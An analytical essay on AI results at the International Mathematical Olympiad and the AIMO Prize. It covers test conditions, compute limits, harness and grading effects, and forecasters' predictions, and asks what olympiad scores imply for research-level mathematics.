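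Rerunning a program doesn't reduce the luck involved in which problems are chosen. That luck matters most at the IMO because it has only six problems. Epoch AI judged that five of the 2025 problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was far harder. Systems from Google and OpenAI both solved the five and scored 35, exactly the gold threshold. If one of those five had been much harder, the same models might have missed gold.

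### When medals aren't comparable

Google and OpenAI announced those results in July 2025, and Terence Tao responded with a warning about comparing them. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces it in full. Tao imagines an IMO team whose leader changes the rules. The students might get several days per problem, or use computer algebra and the internet. The leader might rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, steer students away from dead ends, or let all six work together. The leader might also submit only the best of their six solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if none is good enough.

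Tao thought that students who might not reliably win bronze under normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of these altered rules. This is plausible because repeated attempts can raise a score substantially. If six students each had an independent 30% chance of solving any given problem, each would average about 13 points out of 42, ignoring partial credit. If their leader could always recognise a correct solution and submit it, the team would average about 37.

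Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, makes the same comparison in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*. AI systems often generate several solutions and grade them to choose one. Riehl notes that human contestants would probably also do better if they could pool their work this way.

The companies disclosed some of their conditions. OpenAI said its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and that three former IMO medallists graded the proofs. Google said its model explored several solutions in parallel, and that it had given the model general hints on IMO problems and a collection of good solutions to earlier problems. The statements Mowshowitz quotes don't give the number of parallel attempts or the amount of hardware.

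The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's 35 points. But Riehl reports that Dolinar also said the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they used or whether people had helped. *IMO 2025* (2025), an attendee's account, objects even to the phrase "officially graded", because consulting a few graders is not the same as the full IMO marking process. It calls for an arbiter outside the AI companies to set and publish the test conditions.

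Mowshowitz accepts Tao's objections but thinks they matter mainly for comparing models of similar ability. An AI system can also work on many copies of a problem at once in ordinary use, so there is no reason to forbid this when asking what AI can do. Mowshowitz adds that almost all high-school students would still score zero with most of the advantages Tao describes. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the 2025 results were trivial, but it doesn't help compare two systems that both scored 35, or judge how much a model improved between two exams taken under different conditions. FeedBagel's *MaxProof*, for instance, reports that a model called M3 also scored 35 on IMO 2025, using a method that spends extra computing on each proof, so the matching score doesn't mean that the three models are equally good.

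### Should a test limit computing power?

AIMO's rounds avoid much of this problem because every entry gets the same hardware and time. A small team can compete with Nvidia without buying more chips for the test itself, though a rich company can still spend more on training. Outsiders can afford to repeat the winning run. The limit also keeps teams from raising their scores with thousands of attempts. A score raised that way would be weak evidence of whether a model is useful at a normal price.

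ARC Prize, another Kaggle contest, reports the cost next to the score. Its 2025 winner scored 24.0% at $0.20 per task. Reporting both makes it easier to judge whether a later system is better or just costs more to run.

A hardware limit can exclude the strongest systems. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Labs Ultra Math SFT* recommends at least eight B200 chips, with about 1.5 terabytes of memory in total, to run that model on one machine. AIMO3's single H100 had 80 gigabytes. Anyone who wants to know whether AI can solve a problem at all, perhaps because one solution would be valuable or dangerous, needs a test without such a limit. The o3-preview test was useful because it showed that AI could solve most of AIMO2's hidden problems, when the best open entry had solved only 34 of them.

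An uncapped result can also be an early sign of what models will soon do cheaply. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* reports that an open-weight model achieved a gold-level score of 30 points on IMO 2026 for 12 cents.

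## How fast did scores rise, and what can a forecaster infer?

The best AI score at the IMO has risen by seven points a year, the value of one problem, and has reached the maximum of 42.

| Year | System | Score | Gold boundary | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 | 29 | The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 | 35 | IMO coordinators |
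| 2025 | Experimental model (OpenAI) | 35 | 35 | Three former IMO medallists, for OpenAI |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42 | 29 | IMO organisers, according to the company |
| 2026 | Celia (Huawei) | 42 | 29 | Unclear |

IMO coordinators marked Gemini's 2025 solutions by the same criteria as students' solutions, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI evaluated its own model and hadn't entered the contest.

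The 2026 scores come from company announcements reported in AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). Xiaohongshu, which runs the social network RedNote, said its model worked within a time limit and without human help, and that the IMO's organisers received its solutions for grading. Only seven of the 666 students scored the full 42 points.

Progress was less steady than it looks from these numbers. In 2024, people translated the problems into Lean, and the system took up to three days. A year later, both companies' models read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the exam's time limit, a much bigger change than the seven-point gain. The 2026 exam was also harder for students. The score needed for gold, which about 8% of contestants win, fell from 35 to 29 (British Mathematical Olympiad, *IMO 2026 results*, 2026).

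### Gold from open-weight models

The best evidence for an open-weight model comes from Nvidia's Nemotron, because official IMO graders awarded its 30 points. Nvidia has also released the models, training data and code.

The run behind that score used nearly 4,800 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour, that is about $19,000 for six problems. The system wrote 384 attempts at each problem in its first round. It accepted a proof only if two versions of the model gave it full marks in all 16 of their checks. Otherwise it revised the best attempts and tried again. On a test set of 300 proofs, graded by a jury of other companies' models, this rule accepted about 1% of the wrong proofs and rejected 81% of the correct ones.

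Cline, which makes a coding agent, reports the same score for DeepSeek V4 Flash for 12 cents. That comparison overstates how well DeepSeek did for the money, because Cline ran each model several times and kept the best mark on each problem, while the 12 cents covers only the best run. If the best marks came from different runs, no single run scored 30.

The grading is another reason for doubt, because language models did it. Nvidia's own checkers and its jury both put Nemotron at about 32 points, two more than the official graders gave it, and the whole difference was on Problems 3 and 6. DeepSeek V4 Flash got five of its 30 points on those two problems. If official graders had given it one point for each, as they did Nemotron, it would have had 27 and a silver medal. (Cline's graders had a marking scheme and reference solutions, which Nvidia's jury did not, so they may have been more accurate.)

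Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 35 in Cline's test. It got full marks, 42, in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), which used a different harness (the program that prompts a model, checks its work and makes it try again). Deedy Das, an investor quoted by AFP, also reported a score of 42.

The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) found that the model GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points on IMO 2026 in its provider's own coding agent and 32.0 in the AutoFyn harness, with no change to the model. Other AI models audited the proofs, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. The 11.3-point gain is larger than the best system's gain in either year since 2024, so anyone plotting scores against dates needs to know which harness produced each one. The harness did not help with every problem, though. In 18 runs, none of the models that the researchers class as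 below the frontier solved Problem 3 in either set-up.

Nemotron's gold came a year after Google's, but open models may have been less than a year behind. The smaller Nemotron-Cascade-2 already had a reported gold-level result on the 2025 problems, though those problems were public by then.

### Why nobody has won the grand prize

AIMO does not appear to have awarded the $5 million grand prize by early December 2026. An NII notice for a July event with AIMO's organisers names the winner of two smaller awards, the MathCorpus Prize and the ProofPilot Prize, but no grand prize winner.

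Nemotron is a public model with an official gold-level score, but the rules in AIMO Prize's *About the Prize* require the winner to perform at that level in a competition that AIMO has approved. The prize isn't formally part of the IMO, so an IMO score doesn't automatically count. Companies' own tests don't count either.

The strongest open models also fall outside the limits of AIMO's recent contests. Nemotron used far more hardware than AIMO3 allowed, and the rules of the proof contest that AIMO Prize announced in June 2026 exclude Nemotron, DeepSeek and Kimi.

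Traders in Manifold's *Will the AIMO Grand Prize be won before 2026?* at one point put the chance at 52%. A trader who correctly expected an AI to reach gold level in 2025 could still have lost by betting yes, because reaching gold level was not enough to win the prize.

The title of Struct's market *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* could also mislead a forecaster. It suggests that any AI would count, but the outcome depends on AIMO or the IMO Grand Challenge, a separate contest with a similar goal. "Yes" was trading at 82 cents on the dollar in an undated snapshot. Only about $6,000 had been traded, so the price is weak evidence of what informed people expected.

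### Why AIMO's winning scores aren't a growth curve

AIMO's winning scores went from 29 to 34 and then to somewhere between 41.5 and 46.5. Harder problems in each round held the scores down, while better chips pushed them up.

The models that teams could start from also improved. Numina won AIMO1 with a model of about 7 billion parameters, and Nvidia won AIMO2 with one of about 14 billion. By AIMO3, teams could download gpt-oss-120b, which has nearly 120 billion. Deleted User 968128 noted a public score of 38 by December 1, 2025, higher than the winning score in AIMO2, which had easier problems. Nitarach's fairly simple program averaged 39.3 with gpt-oss-120b. Much of the gain over AIMO2 therefore probably came from OpenAI's release of that model rather than from the contestants' work.

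Testing each round's winner on the same hidden problems would make the trend clearer. Suppose AIMO2's winner scored 34 on that round's problems but would have scored 22 on AIMO3's, and AIMO3's winner scored 44. The published scores would show a gain of 10 points, but the gain on AIMO3's problems would be 22. Running the newer model on both rounds' hardware would show how much of the gain came from faster chips.

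AIMO did something like this when it gave o3-preview the AIMO2 problems. But o3-preview already scored 47 at its highest setting, which leaves little room for improvement on that set. A new fixed set would have to be hard enough that today's best models fail most of it, and stay secret for years. Once models solve nearly all of a set, the cost of reaching a given score is more informative than the score.

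### What forecasters expected

In early 2022, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed on record about whether an AI would reach IMO gold by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran that year, superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, put it at about 2%, and experts in the field put it at about 9%.

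All of the forecasters thought it unlikely, and it happened in July 2025. That doesn't prove any of them unreasonable, because if a forecaster gives an 8% chance to many different events, about one in 12 should happen.

Yudkowsky gave the outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. The same reasoning favours the experts over the superforecasters by roughly four to one.

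But a different question about the same exams would have favoured Christiano. He gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of those IMOs under contest conditions, and none did. Judging forecasters fairly takes many questions, preferably ones that don't all depend on the same thing. Someone who underestimated AI progress in 2022 would probably have underestimated scores on coding and science tests too, and ten such errors would be much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

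### Epoch AI's case against the 2025 gold

Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that the gold medals revealed little about new AI capabilities. It based this argument on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. Chen rated five of the six problems between 5 and 25, meaning easy to medium, and the sixth at 50, which he calls "brutal". Only one other IMO since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or below.

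AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the 2025 USAMO, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which anyone could use, solved the 2025 problem rated 25 when MathArena gave it four tries. The five solutions therefore didn't show a new level of ability, and failing the sixth problem only ruled out extremely rapid progress. An exam with a problem rated 35 or 40 would have been more useful.

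Epoch AI saw an advance in reliability. The models could submit only one solution per problem, and all five solutions were free of logical gaps.

The argument is still a good interpretation of that exam, but it gave no reason to expect slow progress, because an uninformative test leaves fast progress just as possible. A year later, several systems solved all six problems on an exam that students found harder.

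Epoch AI may also have distinguished too sharply between reliability and ability. Suppose all 20 steps of a proof must be right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, will complete the proof about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 82% of the time. Someone who saw only the finished proofs might think the model had learned a new kind of mathematics, when it had only made fewer errors at each step. Research proofs are often longer than olympiad proofs, so this kind of improvement should matter even more for them.

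### From olympiad problems to research

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests AI on problems from their own unpublished work. The organisers tried the first ten problems on public models before releasing the solutions in February 2026. The models wrote confident proofs of all ten, two of which were correct, according to Scientific American. OpenAI tried an unreleased model on the same problems (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). Five of its proofs appeared to be correct, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

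The second batch was a stricter test. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. Thirty experts then refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions.

The best system, which combined ChatGPT-5.5 Pro with a "council" of other models, solved six or seven of the ten research problems, according to Scientific American. The count is uncertain because some solutions were borderline. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro alone solved four or five, although a version of GPT-5.5 had scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO.

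However, the organisers had checked beforehand that several leading models couldn't solve the problems in 30 minutes, which makes the set harder for AI than a random sample of research questions of similar length.

The comparison with people is also uneven. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the systems fell short of top mathematicians. But each problem came from specialists who had already solved it, so the human score was bound to be ten out of ten, and no single mathematician was asked to solve all ten in a day.

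The solutions varied in originality. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar case, and several write-ups borrowed the author's wording without citing the paper. On a problem about random processes, one system found an approach that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. No system made much progress on a problem in metric geometry. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the solutions often covered routine steps in great detail and skipped over the hardest ones.

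Models have also solved problems that mathematicians had not. Cline notes that they can now solve many open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Cline also mentions solutions released in 2026 to problems such as the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map built from polynomials can be reversed.

The first gold-level scores came seven months before OpenAI's five apparent successes on First Proof and 11 months before the second batch. These gaps come from a single sequence of events, so they don't establish a lead time that forecasters can reuse. Models would usually solve easier problems before harder ones even if olympiad training contributed nothing to research ability. Better general models and more computing could have produced both the olympiad scores and the First Proof results.

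Olympiad success is linked to research success in people, but the same may not be true of AI models. AIMO Prize says that half of all Fields medallists took part in the IMO, and that an IMO gold medallist is 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as an ordinary Cambridge PhD. But a company can train a model on far more olympiad problems than any student could attempt, which may raise the model's score without making it much better at research.

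### Tasks without a checkable answer

Olympiad problems, First Proof and Erdős's open problems all give the solver a precise statement to work on. Experts can check the proof, even if it takes them a long time. Mathematicians also choose which statements are worth proving and invent useful definitions, but Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for testing AI on either.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, even a long run of mathematical successes would be weak evidence about how well AI can set a research agenda or judge a policy.

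Epoch AI's point about reliability suggests the gap may be narrower. No program can mark a proof written in ordinary language, yet models learned to write proofs that experts accept. They might also learn other work in which people recognise quality but can't state exact rules for it. But mathematicians mostly agree on what counts as a valid proof, and they can usually find out within days or months whether they have one. A research agenda may take years to succeed or fail, and experts may still disagree about why.
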